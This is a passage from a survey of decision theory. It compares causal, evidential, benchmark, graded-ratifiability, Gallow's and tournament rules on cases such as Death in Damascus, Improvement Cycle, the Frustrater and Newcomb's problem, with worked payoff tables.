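This is how much better than B the agent expects A to be, on the assumption that she chooses A. He calls it A's *improvement news*. The comparison between the two acts is then

N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A).

If N(A, B) is positive, A brings better improvement news than B, and the agent has a reason to prefer A. The rule uses only differences in value within a state, so it satisfies Gandalf's principle.

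### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their best-known example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo overnight, and finds Death at his door the next day, because the appointment in Death's book was for Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that the book is based on reliable predictions of where people will be. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that the other would have been safer.

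In Gallow's uneven version, Death is more likely to guess Damascus. Death has a 90% chance of being in Damascus if the agent goes there, but only a 60% chance of being in Aleppo if she goes there instead.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 10 | 0 |

The improvement news is:

- Aleppo: 0.6 × (0 − 10) + 0.4 × (10 − 0) = −2
- Damascus: 0.9 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = −8

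Going to either city is bad news, but going to Damascus is worse. N(Aleppo, Damascus) = −2 − (−8) = 6, so she should go to Aleppo.

EDT also favours Aleppo, by 4 to 1, but its ranking depends on payoff levels here too. If Death's being in Damascus also meant that her family received an inheritance she valued at 10, regardless of where she went, EDT would favour Damascus by 10 to 8. The improvement news would still be −2 for Aleppo and −8 for Damascus.

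The CDT ranking of the two cities depends on where she thinks she will go. If a is her confidence that she will go to Aleppo, the CDT values are 9 − 5a for Aleppo and 1 + 5a for Damascus.

| Confidence of going to Aleppo | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 |

CDT favours Aleppo below 80% and Damascus above 80%. If an undecided agent follows CDT's advice, that advice will have changed by the time she has made up her mind.

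This *decision instability* can arise without a predictor. In another of Gallow's papers, *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, a time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders to burn it, and she has time to stop only one. She knows from her history books that the library burned, so whichever general she stops, the other must have had the orders.

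### Is changing advice a fault?

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, defends plain CDT against Egan's counterexamples. He holds that CDT recommends what is best given an agent's current beliefs, and that when those beliefs change, its new advice updates the earlier advice rather than retracting it. In one counterexample, Mary is considering shooting a rival. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and missing would be disastrous for her. CDT recommends shooting while Mary thinks she probably won't shoot. Once she intends to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT recommends against shooting. Armendt thinks Egan mistakenly judges the first recommendation by Mary's later beliefs.

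Gallow finds the instability disturbing because the agent can predict it. Before deciding, she knows that going to Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there. If that evidence matters once she has it, a good rule should take it into account in advance.

Other causal theorists have the agent deliberate until her beliefs settle. In the procedure Solomon (2025) describes in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, the agent works out which act currently looks best, becomes a little more confident that she'll do it, revises her beliefs about the state to match, and repeats. She stops at an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing. In the uneven case, this happens when she is 80% confident of going to Aleppo and both cities are worth 5. According to Armendt, Frank Arntzenius thinks a rational agent must always be in equilibrium, while James Joyce thinks she must reach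 it before choosing because she shouldn't ignore free information. Armendt replies that deliberation takes time and that equilibria can be very hard to find. Since the surviving acts are tied at equilibrium, he suggests just picking one as a shortcut.

That is poor advice in the uneven case, because 90% of the people who pick Damascus die, compared with 60% of those who pick Aleppo. Nine in ten of the people who go to Damascus would have lived if they had gone to Aleppo, so this complaint can be made entirely within the actual state, and Wedgwood should take it seriously. A causal theorist could dismiss it as the one-boxer's complaint that two-boxers end up poor, but no two-boxer would have been richer if they had taken one box.

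Solomon argues that some of the intuitions against CDT are about risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than her worst outcome. This can explain a preference for a safe option, but it can't remove the instability in Death in Damascus. There are only two outcomes, so a cautious agent replaces each city's probability of survival, p, with a smaller weight r(p). The city with the better odds still gets the larger weight, and CDT's advice still changes at 80%. Buchak's theory also ranks outcomes across states from worst to best, which Gandalf's principle forbids. Solomon agrees that risk aversion isn't a complete explanation and calls the right response to pure instability an open problem.

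Some philosophers have also tried to treat the problem from the evidential side. Simon Huttegger developed an account of deliberation on which EDT and CDT lead to the same choice in Newcomb problems. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends this account to cases of instability.

### Two acts: three rules with the same advice

David Barnett's version of the improvement rule, which he calls *graded ratifiability*, treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. In a choice between two acts, A is ratifiable if I_A(A, B) is zero or more. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, but Aleppo falls short by 2 and Damascus by 8, so Aleppo is more ratifiable.

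Wedgwood's halfway benchmark gives the same ranking, because each act's benchmark score is half its improvement news. When there are two acts, all three rules recommend two-boxing, not pressing the Psychopath Button, and going to Aleppo. They also share the problem that they count pressing the button as rational if the reward for killing the psychopaths is large enough.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss worked out the rule again in *More decision theory stuff* (Pruss, August 2025). He imagines two boxes and a nearly perfect predictor who has put $100 in the one it predicts he will choose. He has evidence that he is 75% likely to choose box A, which carries a $10 fee. CDT values A at about $65 after the fee and B at about $25, so it favours paying the fee for A. Pruss thinks this is silly, since he is almost certain to get the $100 whichever box he takes. If we treat the predictor as certain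 to be right, A is $90 better than B on the assumption that he chooses A, and B is $110 better than A on the assumption that he chooses B. Graded ratifiability favours B because its margin is larger.

Pruss later noticed that Barnett had proposed the rule first. He remained dissatisfied with it because he considers it gerrymandered and couldn't see how to extend it to more than two options. He also wonders whether there is any good general way to choose when one has evidence about one's own choice.

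His second worry is serious, because the obvious extension, averaging over the whole menu, fails even in Death in Damascus. Suppose there are five equally good roads to Damascus and only one to Aleppo, and each road counts as an act. The average value of the six acts is 8.33 if Death is in Aleppo and 1.67 if Death is in Damascus. The road to Aleppo scores −1.67 and each road to Damascus scores −1.33. The averaged benchmark now favors Damascus only because more roads lead there. Excluding dominated acts doesn't help, because no road is worse than another in every state.

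CDT has a similar problem. Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves cake in the city where she predicts the agent will go, with the same 90% and 60% reliability. If there is one road to each city, an agent who follows CDT and starts out equally confident of taking each road will go to Damascus. If there are five roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, she starts out 83% confident of going to Aleppo, and CDT sends her there. Gallow proves that duplicates like these never affect his rule.

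### Improvement Cycle

Comparing acts in pairs creates a new difficulty because the results can form a cycle. In Gallow's Improvement Cycle, an agent chooses one of three boxes. A predictor has filled one of them based on a forecast of the agent's choice. The forecast is 80% reliable, and each of the two possible errors has a 10% chance.

| | Predicted P | Predicted Q | Predicted R |
|---|---|---|---|
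| Choose P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Choose Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Choose R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value of each box depends on which one she assumes she'll choose:

| | Assuming P | Assuming Q | Assuming R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of P | $15 | $120 | $15 |
| Value of Q | $10 | $10 | $80 |
| Value of R | $40 | $5 | $5 |

If she chooses P, she expects it to be $5 better than Q. If she chooses Q, she expects it to be $110 worse than P. So N(P, Q) = 5 − (−110) = 115. Likewise, N(Q, R) = 5 − (−75) = 80 and N(R, P) = −10 − (−25) = 15, so P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P.

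Barnett accepts the cycle. On his view, whether she should prefer one act to another depends only on how she would choose between those two, so she should prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Her preference between any two acts therefore doesn't depend on which other acts are available, but the view doesn't determine which box she should take.

Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational and perhaps impossible. He treats each positive N as a reason whose strength is its size. The agent works through these reasons from strongest to weakest, crossing out any preference that would complete a cycle with the ones she has kept. Here she keeps P over Q (115) and Q over R (80), and crosses out R over P (15). She therefore ranks the acts P, Q, R and takes P. Gallow adapted the method from a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman devised, in which the strength of a result is the size of a candidate's majority.

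If all three prizes are $100, each N is 70, so the reasons tie and the order in which she lists them would settle which box comes first. Gallow therefore has her consider the different ways of breaking the tie, subject to some consistency conditions, and permits any act that comes first under at least one of them. All three boxes are then permissible.

The averaged benchmark also selects P in the original case, with a score of about −$7, but it ranks R (−$28) above Q (−$35). So the rules that agreed about two acts now disagree, and about more than which box is best.

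Gallow's method prevents a cycle within any single menu, but the agent's choices still cycle across menus. If she is offered the boxes in pairs, she chooses P over Q, Q over R and R over P. Adding Q to a menu of P and R changes her choice from R to P, although she doesn't want Q. Gallow can say that these are separate decisions, but Wedgwood said much the same about his own three boxes. The advantage of Gallow's rule is that an act that beats every other act in pairwise comparisons always ranks first on the full menu, so adding a terrible option can't displace it.

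### The tournament rule

Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* compares every pair of acts twice, once assuming that the agent chooses the first act and once assuming that she chooses the second. The act with the better total across the two comparisons beats the other, so A beats B exactly when N(A, B) is positive. The theory then ignores the margins of victory. In the version he develops, the permissible acts are the smallest group whose members each beat every act outside it, which voting theorists call the *top cycle*.

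Podgorski tests the rule on several variations of Death in Damascus. In one of them, the agent prefers Aleppo even as a place to die, and she can also go to Babylon, where Death's relatives will catch her. If Death has predicted Babylon, they'll catch her wherever she goes.

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
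| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually much worse. But the averaged benchmark gives it a score of 0, compared with about −266 for Aleppo and −366 for Damascus, because an agent who chooses Babylon couldn't have done better. In the tournament, Aleppo beats Babylon by 101 and Damascus by 200, and Damascus beats Babylon by 1, so Aleppo is the only permissible choice. The rule gets this result without excluding Babylon in advance, so the result stays the same if Babylon is made slightly better, a change that defeats Wedgwood's exclusion.

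The top cycle guarantees several things that benchmark theory doesn't. A dominated act always loses to the act that dominates it, and no act inside the top cycle loses to one outside it. So if a dominated act is permissible, the act that dominates it is permissible too, and the rule never *requires* a dominated act. Adding an impermissible act also never changes which of the others are permissible.

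Rankings still depend partly on the menu, and Podgorski proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule gives every act an overall score based on how good each act looks assuming the agent chooses any given one, and suppose adding a third act never changes how two others compare. Take any acts A and B, and add an act C that has the same value as A both assuming she chooses A and assuming she chooses C. A and C must then tie, so B must compare with A exactly as it compares with C. But C can differ in value from A assuming she chooses B, and B's value assuming she chooses C can differ from its value assuming she chooses A. None of those values can matter, so the rule can use only each act's value assuming she chooses that act, which is its EDT value. Anyone who rejects EDT but wants to give each act an overall score must therefore let the menu affect how acts compare.

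The tournament rule pays this price when there is a cycle, because it then permits every act in it, including all three boxes in Improvement Cycle. Podgorski's own worst case is Three Crates, which he takes from Hare and Hedden. The predictor is perfect:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

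B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A would be impermissible if B were the only alternative, but adding C makes A permissible. Podgorski thinks this is about the worst problem his rule faces, and that it is reasonable not to be troubled by it in such a puzzling case.

Schwarz's first twin case is worse, because neither the tournament rule nor Gallow's method requires the agent to take a guaranteed $60. She gets the $60 by pressing neither the red button nor the green one, and pressing green always pays less. If we treat her confidence in the twin as certainty, red beats pressing neither by 85, pressing neither beats green by 80, and green beats red by 20. The tournament rule therefore permits her to press green. More selective ways of choosing a winner don't help because, as Podgorski points out, they all declare a three-way tie when three acts beat each other in a circle. Gallow's method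 discards green's victory over red and gives first place to red, which pays her $5.

Gallow's rule does better in Schwarz's other twin case, where pressing either button almost certainly paid $10 and benchmark theory recommended pressing neither, which paid nothing. Pressing neither beats pressing green by 35, pressing red beats pressing neither by 15, and the two buttons tie. Gallow's method ranks red first. The top cycle contains all three acts because red only ties with green, so the tournament rule permits pressing neither. A more selective tournament rule could help here, since red is the only act that never loses.

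The costs fall on the rules in different places:

| Rule | Cycles | Effect of an extra act | Dominated acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | None for fixed beliefs | Can reverse the choice between two others by changing her beliefs about what she'll do | Never ranks one above the act that dominates it |
| Averaged benchmark | None on one menu, but choices from pairs can cycle | Can reverse the choice between two others | Can require one, unless excluded in advance |
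| Graded ratifiability | Accepts cyclic preferences | None | Never prefers one to the act that dominates it |
| Gallow's rule | None on one menu, but choices from pairs can cycle | Can reverse the choice between two others | Can rank one first |
| Tournament rule | Permits every act in a winning cycle | Can make a losing act permissible, if the extra act is permissible too | Can permit one, but never requires one |

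Gallow accepts that his rule sometimes favours a dominated act, as it does in Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater, where paying a small fee makes the agent harder to predict. He compares such cases to one in which God lets the agent name any number of days to spend in heaven. Every number is worse than some other number, yet she must be allowed to name one. He argues that if every act is worse than some other act, this can't by itself rule an act out. But the Semi-Frustrater, unlike the heaven case, includes an undominated act that the agent could choose.

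### Three Shells and ratifiable acts

A simpler policy would be to choose a ratifiable act whenever there is one. Brian Skyrms's Three Shells shows what is wrong with this. A perfect predictor has put money under three shells:

| | Predicted F | Predicted G | Predicted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Choose G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Choose H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If she chooses G or H, she'll wish she had chosen the other. Only F is ratifiable, because if she chooses it there is nothing under the other two shells. But F pays $1 and the others pay $9. It would be absurd to give up $8 to avoid missing out on $1.

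The rules that measure differences get this right. If she chooses G, she expects it to be $8 better than F, and if she chooses F, she expects it to be only $1 better than G. So N(G, F) = 7, and likewise N(H, F) = 7. G and H tie. Gallow's rule and the tournament rule both permit either one and reject F.

A defender of ratifiability can reply that the agent should look for a stable state of mind, which may leave her undecided between two acts. If she is certain not to choose F and equally likely to choose G or H, then G and H are each worth $9.50 and F is worth only $1. This state and certainty of choosing F are both equilibria, though this one is plainly better. But if she starts deliberating more than about 89% confident that she will choose F, with the rest split evenly between G and H, F looks best and she will become certain of choosing it. So the reply works only if the theory also tells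 her to prefer the better equilibrium, as Arntzenius's does.

A commenter on Pruss's post suggested something similar, choosing the best of the ratifiable options. Pruss answered with three boxes:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Choose B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| Choose C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

Again, only the worst box, C, is ratifiable. Suppose the payoffs for A fall to $51 and those for B to $50 in the first two columns. A then becomes ratifiable and is the best ratifiable option. So on this policy, making A and B worse while leaving C unchanged would turn C from the right choice into the wrong one.

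Deliberation may also never settle, because some problems have no ratifiable act and no stable state of indecision, as Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria*. He had assumed that causal theorists should accept a ratifiability condition, but says these cases may be a reason to relax it.

### The sure-thing principle

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on which no money will change hands if the world ends tonight. It seems obvious that she can decide as if the world won't end. The *sure-thing principle* generalises this. If her choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and two acts are equally rational if E is false, she should rank them as she would if E were true. CDT satisfies the principle, but Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory does.

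He calls a theory stable if it can rank all the acts using only their values in each state and the probabilities of the states given each act. It doesn't need to know how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act, so its advice can't change as she makes up her mind. The proof needs two further assumptions:

1. An act is irrational if there is some number such that the act is always worth less than it and every other act is always worth more. Even EDT accepts this.
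2. If the agent is neutral about risk, all that matters is the expected value of each act on the assumption that she chooses any given act. A 50% chance of $100 counts the same as a certain $50.

Two versions of Death in Damascus show how the proof works. Living is worth 1 and dying 0. In the first, there is a 10% chance that Death goes to Damascus regardless of any prediction. Otherwise Death follows a perfect prediction. If Death ignores the prediction, the agent lives in Aleppo and dies in Damascus, so Aleppo is better. If Death follows it, the cities are symmetric, so they tie. By the sure-thing principle, Aleppo is better overall.

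In the second version, Death may have lost the appointment book, in which case Death tosses a coin to decide whether she dies, wherever she is. The chance that the book is lost is 20% if she goes to Aleppo and zero if she goes to Damascus. Her choice is evidence about whether the book is lost but doesn't affect it. The two cities are equally good if the book is lost, and they are symmetric again if it isn't, because the prediction is then perfect. By the sure-thing principle, they tie overall.

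But the expected values are the same in both versions:

| | Assuming she goes to Aleppo | Assuming she goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of Damascus | 0.9 | 0 |

The second assumption requires a stable theory to treat the two versions alike. The theory can't both rank Aleppo higher and rank the cities equally, so it must violate the sure-thing principle.

Gallow also proves a version of the result for a weaker principle, which applies only if the two acts lead to the same outcome when E is false. This proof requires the stronger assumption that an agent can remove from the menu any act that is hopeless in the sense of the first assumption. CDT violates this stronger assumption. In Gallow's Three Doors case, P pays $100 and X loses $100. Q pays $101 if the predictor foresaw X, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is more than about 99% confident that she'll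 choose X, then according to CDT she should choose Q. If X is removed from the menu, she should choose P.

Barnett's, Gallow's and Podgorski's rules all recommend Aleppo in the second version of Death in Damascus, because N(Aleppo, Damascus) is (0.1 − 0.9) − (0 − 1) = 0.2. Wedgwood's rule recommends it too. The rules favor Aleppo only because going there is a sign that Death has lost the book, in which case it makes no difference where she goes. She can't affect whether the book is lost, so this looks a lot like managing the news, though the news is about how much is at stake in her state rather than how good the state is. Gandalf's principle allows this, because what is at stake in a state is a difference between acts. But Wedgwood ignored levels because an agent can't control which state she is in, and she can't control the stakes either.

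## Predictors that reward or frustrate a choice

One-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers, even though two-boxers may be right that they can't control what is in the opaque box. Many evidentialists take this as a sign that one-boxing is rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people who face Newcomb's problem every month, each time forgetting the earlier rounds and believing that they will choose only once. Eva, who follows EDT, nearly always makes $1,000,000, while Casey, who follows CDT, nearly always makes $1,000.

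The argument that Eva is rational because one-boxing has the higher expected return is circular. It assumes that EDT is correct, because that return is just the EDT value of one-boxing. Wells thinks evidentialists should instead argue that the best explanation of why Eva is richer than Casey is that she chooses better.

### Richer rooms

Causal theorists explain Eva's wealth differently. Spencer and Wells picture each choice in a room that contains only the agent and the boxes. One-boxers almost always choose in a room with $1,001,000 and leave $1,000 behind, while two-boxers almost always choose in a room with $1,000 and take it all.

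Wells supports this with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent seems to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and gets rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. Nobody would conclude that Blue is the better decision-maker. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains for some property that most one-boxers have, Wells thinks that property makes them rich in the same way that blue eyes make Blue rich.

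On the causal reading, each room is a state, so the wealth argument is a level comparison between people in different states. But the analogy with eye colour has a weakness, because how people make decisions doesn't affect their eye colour but might well affect the property in the scan.

### A fair coin and a light

Wells agrees that wealth can be evidence of rationality if everyone has the same opportunities, and has devised a case in which they do and EDT agents end up poorer. It works as follows:

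1. A fair coin settles whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice that the agent will have to pay.
2. A predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box contains the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free. The predictor turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy it. In the other two cases, a coin toss settles whether the light is on.
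4. The agent can look at the light, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.
5. She buys the box or takes it for free.

Buying the box is always a waste of $3,000, because she gets the same contents either way. But an EDT agent who has seen the light will buy it. Here are the EDT values if the predictor is perfect:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
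| She sees that the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She hasn't seen the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw this and would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice, so it contains the check. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off.

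The EDT agent can foresee all this before she looks, and she would prefer to take the box for free. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and loses $1,000 a month on average. A CDT agent doesn't pay the $2,000, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a month on average. Wedgwood's rule also favours taking the box for free, since buying it is $3,000 worse in every state. Half of the boxes contain checks for both kinds of agent, so EDT agents don't do worse because of the rooms they are in.

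The table also shows why average winnings are a poor guide on their own. People who buy win more on average than people who don't, whether the light is on or off. But overall they win $3,000 less on average, because the light is on for only a quarter of buyers and for three quarters of non-buyers.

An evidentialist can reply that the EDT agent does worse because she can't commit in advance. If she could, EDT would recommend committing to keep the $2,000 and take the box for free. But Wells points out that CDT agents can't commit in advance either and still do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

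This seems right, so evidentialists can't claim that their theory makes people richer wherever the two theories disagree. But it doesn't refute those who never relied on that claim, such as those who argue that one-boxing is simply the more desirable act.

### The Frustrater

CDT agents can also do worse in equal rooms. In Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, an agent takes box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes always contain $100 between them, and a reliable predictor has divided it so as to frustrate her:

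| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

CDT never recommends the envelope. The values of the two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so their CDT values also add up to $100, whatever the agent believes about the prediction. At least one box must therefore have a CDT value of $50 or more. But if she takes that box, she will almost certainly find it empty.

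Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope. People who take a box can't complain about their rooms, which all contain $140. They have better opportunities than people who take the envelope, since the best option in their rooms is usually worth $100 rather than $50. The case assumes that the agent can't choose between the boxes by flipping a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, since that would give her $50 on average.

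The averaged benchmark recommends the envelope. The average value of the three acts is about $46.70 in each column, so with a perfect predictor, each box scores about −$46.70 and the envelope about −$6.70. The later rules that compare acts in pairs also recommend it. She misses out on $10 if she takes the envelope and on the envelope's $40 if she takes a box, so the envelope beats each box by $30.

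A commuter could face a similar choice. She knows that one of two highways is slightly faster than the ferry today and that the other is much slower, but not which is which. If she thinks other commuters reason as she does, whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one. She should take the ferry, even though she is sure that one of the highways would be faster.

### The Semi-Frustrater

In a second case, from Spencer and Wells, the better choice is causally dominated. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives the contents of the box of that colour. One box contains $100 and the other nothing. The predictor has scanned half her brain and put the money in the box that the scan indicated she was less likely to choose. These predictions are 90% accurate for people who use their right hand, but only 50% accurate for those who use their left. Using the right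 hand also earns a $5 bonus.

| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 | $50 |

Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the $100 is. Each left-handed press is therefore causally dominated, and CDT always recommends using the right hand. But agents who use their left hand make $50 on average, while those who use their right make only $15. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent must use her left hand, and that it can be rational to choose a causally dominated act.

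The averaged benchmark favors the left-handed presses if it includes all four acts. The benchmark is then $52.50 in both columns, so each left-handed press scores −$2.50 and each right-handed press −$37.50. But Wedgwood leaves out dominated acts, which removes both left-handed presses. The right-handed presses then score −$40 each, and the agent has to pick one of them. This costs her $35 on average, and it results from the same exclusion that protects his theory from the problem of terrible options.

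Wedgwood can't dismiss this as a comparison between people in different states. The best act pays $105 wherever the money is. On average, right-handers get $90 less than that and left-handers get $55 less, so right-handers do worse even when each person's payoff is compared only with the best available in their own state.

The pairwise rules disagree here. Each left-handed press beats a right-handed press of the other button by 70, but loses by 10 to a right-handed press of the same button. The four acts therefore form a cycle, and the tournament rule permits them all. Gallow's method discards the weaker reasons first and permits only the left-handed presses.

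### Can caution explain the envelope?

Solomon thinks that people who favour the envelope are just being cautious, so the Frustrater poses no new problem for CDT. Buchak's theory of risk weights each improvement on an act's worst outcome by a function of that improvement's probability, and Solomon uses the square function as an example.

Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the predictor foresaw her choosing the envelope, and 25% confident of each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of paying at least $50 and a 25% chance of paying $100. Its value to the cautious agent is 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, so she prefers the $40 in the envelope. If she did not square the probabilities, she would value the box at $50.

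If this kind of caution is rational, causal theorists can adopt a risk-averse version of CDT; otherwise, they can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a familiar mistake.

But the risk-averse version permits taking the envelope only for some beliefs. If an agent is sure that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope, she is also sure that each box contains $50, and a certain $50 is better than a certain $40 however cautious she is. Solomon accepts this. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent keeps revising her beliefs as she deliberates, she ends up about 85% confident that she'll take the envelope, with all three options tied.

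Risk aversion doesn't change CDT's advice about which hand to use in the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand adds $5 to both the best and the worst outcome of pressing a button, so a risk-averse CDT agent will use her right hand too. This suggests that recklessness isn't the main problem with CDT's advice in these cases.

Solomon also discusses a sequel by Spencer, in which the agent first chooses between a room that pays $35 and a room where she'll face the Frustrater. An ordinary CDT agent expects that she would take a box in the second room and probably get nothing, so she chooses the $35, although she could have taken the $40 envelope there. A cautious agent who expects to take the envelope chooses the second room. Causal theorists who think caution is irrational need another answer, and Solomon doesn't claim to have one that clearly works.

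### When a value can guide a choice

If choosing a dominated act is rational in the Semi-Frustrater, two-boxers can't simply appeal to dominance in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers themselves, offer a different argument, which depends on when a value can guide a choice.

The first example is a firefighter who has worked out the CDT value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, then lost the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door is worth 9, and that one of the others is worth 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. She has no time to recalculate. She should use the middle door, although another has a higher CDT value. So an agent can be unable to follow CDT values, just as she can be unable to follow actual values when she doesn't know what is in a box.

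Spencer and Wells therefore apply their condition on actual value to every kind of value. An agent has *access* to a value if she is in a position to know which act has the most of it, and *stable* access if she would still be in that position on the assumption that she chooses that act. A value can guide her only if she has stable access to it.

Another case shows why stability matters. Four boxes are in a row. The middle two are transparent and contain $9 each. The end two are opaque, and one contains $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor has put the $10 in the end box farther from the one the agent will choose. She expects to choose the middle-left box, so she can know that the $10 is in the far-right box. But if she decides to take the far-right box instead, she loses her reason for thinking the $10 is there. She should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows that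 another box contains more.

The same thing happens in the Semi-Frustrater. The agent may know which right-handed press currently has the highest CDT value, but not on the assumption that she makes it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, she can be certain that she'll take both boxes and still know that doing so is worth $1,000 more. Spencer and Wells's argument for two-boxing is then:

1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one act has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
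2. In Newcomb's problem, she has stable access to the fact that two-boxing has the highest actual value.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

An ideal reasoner always has this kind of access when one act causally dominates *all* the others, but no act does so in the Semi-Frustrater. The argument therefore gives Wedgwood a good reason to reject some dominated acts, but not to exclude all of them, as he needs to. It doesn't remove his terrible options, because no single act dominates all the others on the menus that include them.

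One-boxers must either reject the first premise or deny that an act's actual value makes it objectively right. Ahmed suggested the second option to Spencer and Wells. He proposed that the objectively right act is the one an agent would expect to be best if she knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so those facts don't include its contents, and one-boxing can be objectively right.

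Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater case. Suppose box A in fact contains the $100. Taking A is surely the objectively right act, but Ahmed's proposal implies that taking the envelope is, because the agent's choice is evidence about where the money is. This result is a real problem for the proposal, though a one-boxer who already ignores the friend who can see inside the opaque box may be willing to accept it.

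The guidance principle has drawbacks too. It doesn't cover cases where an agent lacks stable access, though Spencer and Wells suggest that she should then use the most causally detailed expected value to which she does have stable access. And in their version of Three Shells, what the principle requires depends on what the agent already expects to choose. If she is confident that she'll choose the $1 shell, she must choose it, even though people who choose either of the other shells usually get $9.

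### Judging theories by their results

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) rejects the view that we should compare agents' results only when their situations are equal. Greene thinks we should test decision theories much as scientists test medicines, by changing one thing and seeing what follows. The tests are thought experiments that assume the agent's beliefs match the real chances, so that we don't blame a theory for an agent's false beliefs.

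The result of such an experiment depends on what we vary. If we vary the *act* and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, the contents of the opaque box stay the same and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If we vary the *theory* that people follow, the predictor's forecasts also change, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. Greene favours the second experiment because it is odd to regard being rational as a handicap.

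Two-boxers sometimes complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene denies this, because the predictor pays anyone who seems likely to one-box, whatever theory they follow. If a predictor instead paid people just for believing in EDT, Greene thinks the case would be no evidence about which theory is best.

Greene isn't defending EDT. In the smoking case, the experiment favours smoking, because neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it causes the gene. EDT agents also tend to end up poor if they can see what is in both boxes before choosing, because they take both boxes whatever they see and the predictor foresees this.

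Gandalf's principle is compatible with much of this. Suppose someone can choose a decision theory *before* the predictor scans her brain. Her choice can still affect the contents of the box, so they aren't yet part of the state, and by CDT's own standard she should become a one-boxer. It doesn't follow that one-boxing is rational once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Greene's test identifies which theory it is best to have, and a causal theorist can say that this is a different question from what to do now.

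### How much the theory affects the prediction

The success-first argument for one-boxing assumes that changing people's decision theory would change the predictor's forecasts. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) works out how large this effect has to be. He takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could teach everyone the same theory and wants them to be as well off as possible on average.

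Let x be the smaller prize and z the larger one. Let q(CDT) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone learns CDT, and q(EDT) the same probability if everyone learns EDT. If CDT agents all take two boxes and EDT agents all take one, their average winnings are

CDT: x + z × [1 − q(CDT)]

EDT: z × [1 − q(EDT)]

So CDT agents do better exactly when

q(CDT) − q(EDT) < x / z.

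With Newcomb's prizes, x / z is 0.001. Teaching people CDT instead of EDT gains them $1,000, but it costs them $10,000 on average if it makes the predictor even one percentage point more likely to forecast two-boxing.

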